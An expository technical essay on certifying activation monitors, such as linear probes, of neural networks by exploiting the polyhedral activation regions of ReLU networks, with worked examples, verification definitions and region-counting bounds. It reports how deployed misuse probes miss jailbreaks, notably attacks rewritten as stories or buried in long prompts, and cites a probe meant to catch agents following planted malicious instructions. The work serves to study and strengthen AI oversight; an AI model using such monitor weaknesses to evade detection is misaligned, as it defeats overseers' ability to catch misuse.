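# Using the Piecewise-Linear Regions of Neural Networks to Certify Monitors of Their Internal Activations

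## What a certified monitor of activations has to prove

An activation monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes internally while it runs, and raises an alarm when those numbers meet a stated condition. AI companies now run such monitors on commercial language models, mainly to catch attempts at misuse, and judge them by their error rates on test prompts. A certified monitor would have a stronger guarantee, based on a mathematical proof about which internal numbers can occur for every input in a stated set. The main reason to think such proofs are possible is that a common type of network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and acts on each one as a linear map plus a constant. One has to decide what the proof should establish before asking whether this geometry helps, because "the monitor is guaranteed to work" can mean several different things.

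### Layers, transformers and probes

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Most of the operations are affine, meaning that they multiply their inputs by constants and add a constant. The rest are activation functions. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$. Albarghouthi's smallest example feeds $2x+1$ into a ReLU, giving $\max(0, 2x+1)$. The output is zero (the unit is "off") for $x$ below $-\tfrac12$ and increases with slope 2 above it. A layer does this many times in parallel. It computes $Wx+b$ from an input vector $x$, using a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, and applies the ReLU to each entry. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The *activation* at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for a given input.

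Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer adds something to each vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Attention, the first half of a layer, moves information between tokens. It adds a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens to each token's vector. The weights depend on the tokens' vectors through softmax, a formula that uses exponentials.

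The second half is the MLP block, which applies an affine map, an activation function, and another affine map to each token separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe the block neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. If the activation function is a ReLU, a neuron that is off adds nothing.

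The residual stream holds a great deal of information that nobody can read by eye, so developers usually extract it with a probe. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that they train on activations from labelled examples to predict some property, such as whether a prompt contains a request for help with a cyberattack. Spanioli and David (2026) note in *GATEWATCH* that probes appeal as monitors because the model has to compute the activations anyway, so running a probe takes much less compute than running a second language model to check the conversation.

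AI developers now use activation probes to monitor deployed models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Google's Gemini. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes whatever it flags to a separate classifier.

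### The central claim

Fix a layer $\ell$ and write $h(x)$ for the activation there on input $x$. Choose an *input set* $X$, the inputs that the guarantee has to cover, and a *flagged region* $F$, the set of activations on which the monitor raises an alarm. The central claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad h(x) \notin F.$$

Put another way, the *reachable set*, meaning all the activations that inputs in $X$ produce, has no point in common with $F$.

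This is an ordinary verification problem in which the activation $h(x)$ is treated as the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* defines the standard problem as deciding whether any input to a network satisfies a given condition and produces an output that satisfies a given unsafe condition. If we delete every layer after $\ell$, $h(x)$ is the output of the remaining network. A verifier built to check outputs can therefore, in principle, check activations too, provided it can handle the types of layer that remain.

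A language model has finitely many possible prompts of any given length, but too many to check one at a time. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier therefore has to treat whole sets of inputs at once, and the convenient sets are continuous, such as all vectors within some distance of a given vector. A proof over a continuous set also covers every real prompt whose token vectors lie inside it, but a proof may fail because of a vector that no prompt produces.

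Now take the simplest monitor, a linear probe. It computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$ from learned weights $w$ and a learned constant $b$, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. The flagged region is then

$$F = \{v : w \cdot v + b > t\},$$

which is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. In practice developers often squash the score into a probability first. That relabels the threshold and leaves the boundary where it was. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline averages the scores of all the tokens in the prompt, and this too gives a half-space, in the larger space where the token vectors sit end to end. (Their attention probes weight the tokens by exponentials of the activations, and the boundary becomes curved.)

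For a linear probe, the central claim is that the largest score any input in $X$ can produce is at most $t$.

### Sound, complete, certificate

A toy network shows what proving this involves. Let the input be two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and let the layer have two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The probe computes the score $s(x) = h_1 + h_2$ and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1 on its own. When both are on, the score is $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. The score is also at most 1 when at least one unit is off, so no input triggers the alarm. The bound $s(x) \le 1$, together with this argument, is a *certificate*: a proof, or a bound from a sound computation, that holds for every member of the input set.

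Suppose a faster method bounds each unit separately, giving $h_1 \le 1$ and $h_2 \le 1$, and adds the bounds to get $s(x) \le 2$. This bound is correct, but 2 is above 1.5, so it does not show whether the alarm can go off.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lets a verifier return true, false or unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every instance. The faster method is sound because its bounds enclose the true values, but incomplete because those bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, as *FAME (2026)* explains. Giving up completeness is often sensible, since the exact problem is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability? (2026)* notes, but giving up soundness defeats the purpose because the verifier could then certify a false property.

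Searching for attacks has the opposite weakness. A single input in $F$ refutes the central claim, but failing to find one does not prove it, and Szász and colleagues class verification by such a search as unsound. The same is true of extensive red-teaming, where people deliberately try to break a system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a system that uses linear probes. No single attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. I think this is good evidence that the system is difficult to attack, but it does not certify the system.

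Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. A certificate that is sound for the ideal $h$ is therefore not necessarily sound for the program that runs on the chip.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a monitor "guaranteed" or "reliable" might mean any of these:

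- **Unreachability.** No input in $X$ produces an activation in $F$. This is the central claim.
- **No misses.** Every harmful input produces an activation in $F$.
- **Local robustness.** The monitor's verdict on one particular input stays the same under every small change to that input.
- **Low test error.** The monitor made few mistakes on a test set.

The value of proving unreachability depends on $X$. If $X$ contains every input the system could receive and $F$ does mark a dangerous internal state, the proof is a safety guarantee in the classical sense, which Albarghouthi describes as a program never getting to a bad state. If $X$ contains only harmless prompts, the same proof shows that the monitor raises no false alarms on them. For a set of harmful prompts, it shows that the monitor fails to flag any of them. Raising $t$ above every reachable score makes the unreachability claim true,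 but it also makes the monitor useless. A verifier also cannot establish whether $F$ captures the behaviour of interest.

The no-misses claim is the one most people want from a monitor. For the linear probe, it means that the smallest score over the set $H$ of harmful inputs is above $t$. Proving this is the same kind of computational problem as before, with a lower bound instead of an upper one. The difficulty is specifying $H$, because this is the only one of the four claims that needs a formal definition of harm, and none exists. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats and translating English into Hindi, tasks for which people use deep learning because they cannot define them mathematically.

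One could substitute a precisely defined set of attacks. Kramár and colleagues treat known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) as functions that turn one string into another, and apply them to a list of attack prompts that experts labelled. A proof that the probe flags every resulting prompt would be valid, but it would cover only those prompts and tricks, and an attacker could use a different trick. This limit matters because the probe they selected for further study missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attacks, but 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

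Local robustness does not require a definition of harm, which is a large part of why it is the most-studied property in the field. Here $X$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of a chosen input $x^*$. If the monitor does not flag $x^*$, robustness is the central claim applied to this ball. If the monitor does flag $x^*$, one has to show that the whole ball stays inside $F$. In the toy example, if the threshold is lowered to 0.8, unreachability over the full square fails because the input $(1, 0)$ scores 1. But if each coordinate moves by at most 0.1 from $(0.5, 0.5)$, the score never exceeds 0.2, so the verdict there is provably stable.

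A probe's verdict can be wrong and still have an excellent robustness certificate, as may happen when the probe misses a harmful prompt by a wide margin. The margin, which is the distance from $h(x^*)$ to the probe's boundary, is easy to compute, but proving robustness also requires a bound on how far a small change in the input can move the activation. That bound has to come from analysing all the layers between the input and the activation.

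Low test error does not prove anything about inputs outside the test set. For the linear probe, test error is how often the score fell on the wrong side of $t$, and this rate can change drastically with the kind of input. For example, the averaging linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) similarly found that a good summary statistic does not guarantee a working alarm. One probe had to predict whether a language-model agent would carry out a planted malicious instruction it had just read. The probe scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. But with its threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant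 to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0%.

The chance of an error also grows with repeated attempts. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts at the same task. A certificate that holds for every $x \in X$ still holds across all ten attempts, as long as all ten inputs are in $X$.

Statistics can turn test results into a theorem, but not the one a certified monitor needs. Gao calculates that 59 independent safe cases are enough to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of new safe cases will exceed. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it limits only the false-alarm rate. It gives no assurance about any single input, especially one that an attacker chose because the monitor gets it wrong.

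## How ReLU layers cut their input space into polyhedra

A proof of unreachability over a continuous input set has to cover infinitely many inputs. If a network consists only of affine maps and ReLUs, it computes a single affine map on all inputs that share the same combination of on and off units. The number of combinations is finite, so a finite calculation can determine reachability exactly.

Here is an example small enough to do by hand. The inputs are the points of the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$, and the layer has two units:

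$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$. Can any input in the square set it off?

### From a pattern to an affine map

A unit's *pre-activation* is the number that enters its ReLU. The unit is on if this number is positive and off otherwise. An *activation pattern* lists which units are on and off for a given input. At $(0.5, 0)$ both pre-activations in the example are 0.5, so both units are on. At $(0, 0.5)$ they are 0.5 and $-0.5$, so only the first unit is on.

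Now take a network with any number of layers and fix a pattern. In layer $k$, the ReLU then does the same thing as a diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The first layer has pre-activations $W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$ and outputs $D^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)})$. Feeding this into the second layer gives the pre-activations

$$W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)}x + W^{(2)}D^{(1)}b^{(1)} + b^{(2)},$$

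which is again a matrix times $x$ plus a constant. The same substitution works at every later layer. If the pre-activations of layer $k-1$ are $A^{(k-1)}x + c^{(k-1)}$, those of layer $k$ are $A^{(k)}x + c^{(k)}$ with

$$A^{(k)} = W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}A^{(k-1)}, \qquad c^{(k)} = W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}c^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}.$$

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, carry out this substitution for any piecewise-linear activation function. They conclude that such a classifier is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each applying to its own part of the input space. Similarly, the score of a linear probe on an inner layer is an affine function of the input as long as the pattern stays fixed.

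Networks with several other common components also divide their input space into polyhedra. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, note that their results also hold for convolutions, pooling and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in the residual stream. Batch normalization, which rescales activations, becomes an affine map once training ends and its statistics are fixed, as Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AffineLens*.

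### One inequality for each unit

The affine formula holds only for inputs that have the chosen pattern, so we also have to find those inputs. A first-layer unit is on when its pre-activation, an affine function of $x$, is positive. This condition is a linear inequality that selects a half-space of the input space. The pre-activation of second-layer unit $j$ equals row $j$ of $A^{(2)}x + c^{(2)}$ among the inputs that satisfy all the first-layer inequalities, though it is not affine over the whole input space. Requiring that unit to be on or off therefore adds one more linear inequality, and each later unit adds another. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use this layer-by-layer induction to prove that the inequalities together select exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern.

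The set of those inputs is the pattern's *activation region*. It is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which makes it a convex polyhedron.

A unit counts as on only when its pre-activation is strictly positive ($>0$), so the polyhedron is missing some of its faces, and optimization software needs them included. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, explain that one can replace $>$ with $\ge$ because the pre-activation is zero on the boundary, so the unit outputs zero whether it counts as on or off.

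Because each region is convex, if two inputs share an activation pattern, every point on the straight line between them shares it too. A linear probe's score changes at a constant rate along that line, so if neither endpoint triggers the alarm, no point between them does.

Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with inputs $x$ and $y$ and two hidden layers of three units each. They take the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The six units give six inequalities:

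$$x > 0,\quad y > 0,\quad -y \le 0,\quad y - x > 0,\quad y > 0,\quad 0 \le 0.$$

Only $x > 0$ and $y > x$ matter, because the other four inequalities follow from them. On this wedge the network outputs $-x$. Redundant inequalities are common. To test for one, Vincent and Schwager maximize its left-hand side subject to all the others. If the maximum stays within the bound, they remove the inequality. A preliminary check that takes less computation encloses the region in a box and finds up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

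Many activation patterns have no region. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, one first-layer unit receives $y$ and another receives $-y$, so no input turns both on. Only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur.

### Why boundaries bend

A unit's boundary is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. For a first-layer unit, the boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In the example, the boundaries are the two diagonals of the square.

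Deeper units have boundaries with kinks. Adding a second-layer unit with pre-activation $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ to the example shows this. Where both first-layer units are on, the pre-activation equals $2x_1 - 1$, so the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0.5$. Where only $h_1$ is on, it equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so the boundary is the sloped line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The boundary passes through $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, -1)$ in straight segments. It bends where it crosses a diagonal because one of the unit's inputs switches on or off there.

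This is also the boundary of a probe that raises an alarm when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. The activations that trigger the alarm form a half-space, but the inputs that produce them do not form a convex set. The inputs $(0.2, 1)$ and $(0.2, -1)$ both score 1.2, while their midpoint, $(0.2, 0)$, scores 0.4. A single set of linear inequalities therefore cannot describe the inputs that trigger this probe.

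Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give an example in which a boundary closes on itself. Three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions, a triangle with six regions around it. The boundary of a second-layer unit forms a ring around the triangle and splits each of the six outer regions in two, making 13 regions in total. The boundary does not enter the triangle because all three first-layer units are off there, so the second-layer unit receives a constant input. A second-layer unit's boundary can also consist of several disconnected pieces.

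The activation regions are still convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for almost all choices of weights, a unit's boundary is flat inside each region produced by the earlier layers. The boundary bends only where two of those earlier regions meet, so the pieces on either side of a bend belong to different regions. The regions therefore form a tree, as *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes, in which every region at one layer lies inside a single parent region from the layer before. For a monitor that reads layer $\ell$, the tree stops at layer $\ell$, because later units may cut the input space more finely but cannot affect the activation that the monitor reads.

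### Six meanings of "region"

Published results about regions are hard to compare, because the word has several meanings. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in common use. Their six-unit network, which computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition:

| Notion | What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
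| Activation region | All inputs with one pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with one affine function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the network computes one affine function | 3 |
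| Closed connected region | The same with closed sets of full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible full-dimensional set with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The number never increases from one row to the next, and Stargalla and colleagues give examples in which each step is a strict decrease. The first two notions depend on how the network computes its function, while the other four depend only on the function and so give the same number for differently wired networks that compute the same function.

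The difference between open and closed sets has caused errors. A closed connected region can continue along a thin slice through the interior of another one, which open regions cannot do. According to Stargalla and colleagues, one published algorithm meant to find closed connected regions does not find them, though a small adjustment makes it count open ones.

*Linear region* usually means the open connected region, and Hanin and Rolnick use the term this way. They prove that every linear region is a union of activation regions, up to boundaries. Activation regions merge when, for example, an entire layer is off, so that differences in the activation patterns of earlier layers no longer affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick also show that, for typical weights, the network computes different functions on most activation regions, so the numbers of linear regions and activation regions are similar.

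Which activation regions merge also depends on the output we look at. In the two-unit example, the layer has four activation regions, but a probe that reads only $h_1$ has two linear regions, one on each side of a diagonal.

Activation regions are safer to use in proofs than linear regions, because a linear region need not be convex. In the six-unit example, the network outputs $-y$ on the lower half-plane and also on the wedge between the positive $x$-axis and the diagonal above it. Together these form a single linear region that is not convex, so no system of linear inequalities describes it. The region consists of three proper activation regions and the lines between them, and each of these activation regions can be described by its own system of linear inequalities.

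A verifier can skip the activation regions that are only lines or points, because the full-dimensional regions, with their boundaries included, cover the entire input space. Each region's affine formula also holds on its boundary because the network is continuous.

Hanin and Rolnick define activation regions with strict inequalities for both on and off, which excludes every input where some pre-activation is exactly zero. This excluded set is normally negligible, but *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) gives a two-layer network in which it has full dimension. The same thing happens in the two-unit example if we add a second-layer unit with pre-activation $h_1 + h_2$ and no constant. Its pre-activation is zero on the whole left-hand quarter of the square, where both first-layer units are off, so a verifier that checked only the strict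 regions would miss that quarter. Stargalla and colleagues avoid this problem by counting zero as off, so every input belongs to a region.

### One linear program for each region

A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Inside one activation region, checking the central claim about a monitor is a linear program.

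Suppose $X$ is a polyhedron, such as a box, and the activation on some region $R$ is $h(x) = Mx + m$. For a linear probe, one maximizes

$$w \cdot (Mx + m) + b \quad \text{subject to } x \in X \text{ and } x \in R,$$

and compares the result with the threshold. More generally, $F$ can be any polyhedron $\{v : Cv \le d\}$. Substituting $Mx + m$ for $v$ turns membership in $F$ into the condition $CMx \le d - Cm$, which is again a set of linear inequalities on $x$. The linear program then only has to determine whether any $x$ satisfies these inequalities together with those of $X$ and $R$.

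If no region contains such an $x$, no input in $X$ reaches $F$. If some region does, the solver returns an input that sets off the alarm. The method is therefore sound and complete, at least for the ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this procedure, listing the regions and solving a linear program on each, to decide whether a network maps one polyhedron into another.

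If $X$ or $F$ is a union of several polyhedra, one solves a separate program for each combination. If $X$ is a round ball, the programs are no longer linear, although Jordan and colleagues show that quadratic programs can find the nearest point, in Euclidean distance, at which a classifier's decision changes. The reduction fails for attention probes because their boundaries are curved.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids multiplying out the matrices by keeping every pre-activation $s$ and every output $z$ as a separate variable. Each ReLU must then satisfy either $s \le 0$ and $z = 0$, or $s \ge 0$ and $z = s$. Fixing an activation pattern selects one of these cases for every unit, and the resulting constraints define a polyhedron in the larger space of inputs, pre-activations and outputs. The activation region is the projection of this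 polyhedron onto the input coordinates.

Wei and colleagues find the regions by starting from a bounded input polyhedron and dividing it layer by layer, keeping only the boundaries that cross the region being divided. Vincent and Schwager instead move from region to region. They run the network on one input, read off its activation pattern, compute the polyhedron, and discard redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality corresponds to a face with a neighbouring region on the other side. Jordan and colleagues show that, for weights in general position, crossing a face flips exactly one unit, and Vincent and Schwager give a rule for the exceptions, where several units share a boundary. The search reaches every region, and it can stop early if it finds an input that violates the property.

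Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the average number of faces per region is at most twice the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. This also limits the average number of neighbours a region has. The main computational burden is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### The example, solved exactly

The two diagonals divide the square into four triangles, one for each pattern:

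| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Part of the square | Activation $(h_1, h_2)$ | Score | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right: $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$ | $2x_1$ | 2, along the edge $x_1 = 1$ |
| on | off | top: $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $(x_1 + x_2,\ 0)$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2, at $(1, 1)$ |
| off | on | bottom: $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2, at $(1, -1)$ |
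| off | off | left: $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

The largest score anywhere in the square is 2. The alarm needs 2.5, so no input can set it off.

Each row also yields a proof that readers can check without trusting the solver. In the top triangle, adding the inequalities $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. In the right triangle, doubling $x_1 \le 1$ gives $2x_1 \le 2$. For every linear program that has a maximum, multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results proves the bound.

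Working backwards from $F$ gives the same answer. When both units are on, reaching $F$ requires $2x_1 \ge 2.5$, or $x_1 \ge 1.25$, which is outside the square. When only one is on, the score is either $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, and neither exceeds 2 in the square. If the threshold were 2, the first linear program would return a counterexample such as $(1, 0)$, where both units output 1.

The table also determines the reachable set. The right-hand triangle of the square has corners $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which the layer sends to $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. An affine map sends a triangle to the triangle spanned by the images of its corners, so every point in this new triangle is reachable. The top and bottom parts of the square map onto two sides of the new triangle, and the left part maps to $(0,0)$, so this triangle is the whole reachable set.

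Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, prove that if the input set $X$ is a union of polyhedra, the reachable set at every layer is too, though it need not be convex. For example, two units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1 produce an L-shaped set, because at most one of them is on at a time. For a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven units, Xiang and colleagues computed a reachable set made up of 1,250 polyhedra. They checked it by running the network on 8,000 inputs from a grid, and every output fell inside the set.

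Bounding each unit separately is too loose here, as it was for the earlier toy network. The tightest possible bounds on both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0 and 2. Together these bounds give the box $[0,2] \times [0,2]$, whose top corner $(2,2)$ has a score of 4, and more than a quarter of the box lies in $F$.

The extra area comes from treating the two units as if they had separate inputs. Unit $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $(1,1)$, where $h_2$ is 0, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only at $(1,-1)$, where $h_1$ is 0. When both units are on, raising $x_2$ increases $h_1$ and decreases $h_2$ by the same amount, so $x_2$ cancels out of the score. The box alone can certify this monitor only for thresholds above 4, while the four linear programs certify it for every threshold above 2.

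## What counts of linear regions say about the cost of a proof

The example in the square took four linear programs because its two units create four activation regions. The same procedure settles reachability for any ReLU network, but the work grows with the number of regions, which can be astronomical for networks of realistic size. These counts show when listing the regions is workable, but they don't show that certifying a monitor on a realistic network is impossible.

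### Regions of a single layer

Each unit in a first layer has a flat boundary, so counting the layer's activation regions means counting the pieces into which hyperplanes cut the input space. In the plane, one line makes two pieces. A second line crosses both of them and makes four. A third line, if it meets the other two at different points, crosses three of the four pieces and makes seven. For $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions, the largest possible number of regions is

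$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j},$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ things out of $n$. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. For three lines in the plane it gives $1+3+3=7$. Three units have eight conceivable patterns, so one of them never occurs.

The number of regions reaches this maximum when the hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that moving them slightly does not change the number. Randomly chosen hyperplanes are in general position, so a single layer typically has the maximum number of regions.

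For 3,072 ReLU units that read 768 inputs, about the size of one MLP block in a small language model, the formula gives about $4 \times 10^{748}$ regions. No computer could list all the regions, even though they are a tiny fraction of the $2^{3072}$ (about $6 \times 10^{924}$) conceivable patterns.

That number is so large mainly because the input dimension is high. If all the inputs of interest lie in one plane, the same 3,072 units divide the plane into at most 4,720,129 regions, and a line into at most 3,073. At one millisecond per linear program, a solver would finish the plane in about 80 minutes.

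### What depth can do at worst

Further layers can multiply the regions by folding the input space. Consider $t(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 4x-4)$, which two ReLU units can compute. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $t$ rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0. Applying $t$ twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times, which takes ten layers of two units, gives 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 2. A single layer of 20 units can make at most 21 pieces.

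Montúfar and colleagues fold along every input coordinate at once. For $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least as large as the input dimension $d$, they prove that some choice of weights produces at least

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. The first $L-1$ layers send many separate patches of the input space onto the same cube. Every cut that the last layer makes in the cube then appears in all of the patches.

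Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improve this lower bound slightly and prove an upper bound,

$$\sum \binom{n_1}{m_1}\binom{n_2}{m_2}\cdots\binom{n_L}{m_L}.$$

The sum runs over all lists of non-negative integers $m_1, \dots, m_L$ in which each $m_l$ is at most $d$, at most $n_l$, and at most $n_i - m_i$ for every earlier layer $i$. The limits $n_i - m_i$ account for dimensions lost when units are off. Where only $k$ units of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most $k$ dimensions, and no later layer can restore the missing ones.

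For a network with two inputs and two layers of three units, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) multiplies 7 by 7 to get a ceiling of 49 regions. The bound of Serra and colleagues lowers this to 40. Even in the most favourable arrangement, three of the seven first-layer regions have only one unit on. In those three, the second layer receives a single varying number, so its three units can cut each region into at most four pieces instead of seven. The total is therefore $4 \times 7 + 3 \times 4 = 40$.

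For two inputs and 30 units, the formulas give these numbers:

| Arrangement of the 30 units | Result | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 30 | Exact maximum | 466 |
| Three layers of 10 | Lower bound on the maximum, Montúfar and colleagues | 35,000 |
| Three layers of 10 | Lower bound on the maximum, Serra and colleagues | 72,576 |
| Three layers of 10 | Upper bound, Serra and colleagues | 175,616 |
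| Any | Number of conceivable patterns | 1,073,741,824 |

The advantage of depth depends on having few inputs. Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can have more regions than the same units divided into several equal layers. The single layer can then produce every possible activation pattern, while the deep network loses dimensions from one layer to the next.

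### What depth does on average

The folding constructions need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, take a network of $3n+4$ units that computes a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth and add random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases, which removes most of the teeth. This is consistent with the earlier observation by Montúfar and colleagues that sufficiently small changes to the weights never reduce the number of linear regions, because "sufficiently small" can mean extremely small when the regions are thin.

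For randomly initialised networks, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their paper on activation patterns extends this to higher dimensions. Let $N$ be the number of units and $C$ a cube in the input space that is not too small. If $N \ge d$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of activation regions that meet } C]}{\text{volume of } C} \le \frac{(TN)^d}{d!},$$

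where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random weights and biases. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- The biases still have a density once the weights and the other biases are known.
- The gradients of the pre-activations with respect to the input are not too large on average.
- The biases do not concentrate too heavily around any values.

The constant $T$ depends on the limits in the last two assumptions. The theorem excludes networks that use the same weights in several places.

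Depth does not appear explicitly in the bound, although $T$ could grow with it. Hanin and Rolnick argue that $T$ does not grow too large at initialisation in wide networks with the usual random weights. This is not guaranteed after training, so they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the activation regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The number on each plane started near $N^2/2$ and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 regions. The lower bound of Serra and colleagues shows that some choice of weights would give more than three million.

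This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce the exponential folds, at least in small networks and on planes. This result does not help with wide inputs, because $N^d/d!$ is still exponential in $d$. For 3,072 units and 768 inputs, it is about $10^{794}$. That is more than the exact count for a single layer, because the approximation is only accurate when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

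### Computing the count is hard too

Bounds on the number of regions don't determine how many a particular trained network has. Stargalla and colleagues prove that finding this number is #P-hard under all six of their definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. A problem in #P is to count the solutions to something, while the corresponding NP problem is to decide whether any exist. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem could be used to solve every NP problem quickly, so counting regions is also NP-hard.

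Counting linear regions is hard because it includes a hard counting problem on graphs. We can build a network from any graph by giving each vertex its own input and each edge between vertices $u$ and $v$ a unit that computes $\max(0, x_u - x_v)$. The unit is on when $x_u$ is larger than $x_v$ and off when it is smaller, so we can draw the edge as an arrow from the larger input to the smaller. The arrows can never form a loop, because some input would then have to be larger than itself. Each full-dimensional region therefore corresponds to one way of directing all the edges without a loop. A triangle has six of these, since two of the eight ways to direct its edges form loops. Counting the loop-free ways to direct a general graph is known to be #P-complete.

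Even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, but there is a fast method for one hidden layer. With three or more hidden layers and $d$ inputs, it is also NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of the number of regions within any factor smaller than $2^d+1$. Stargalla and colleagues prove a similar result for two hidden layers, with a somewhat weaker exponential factor.

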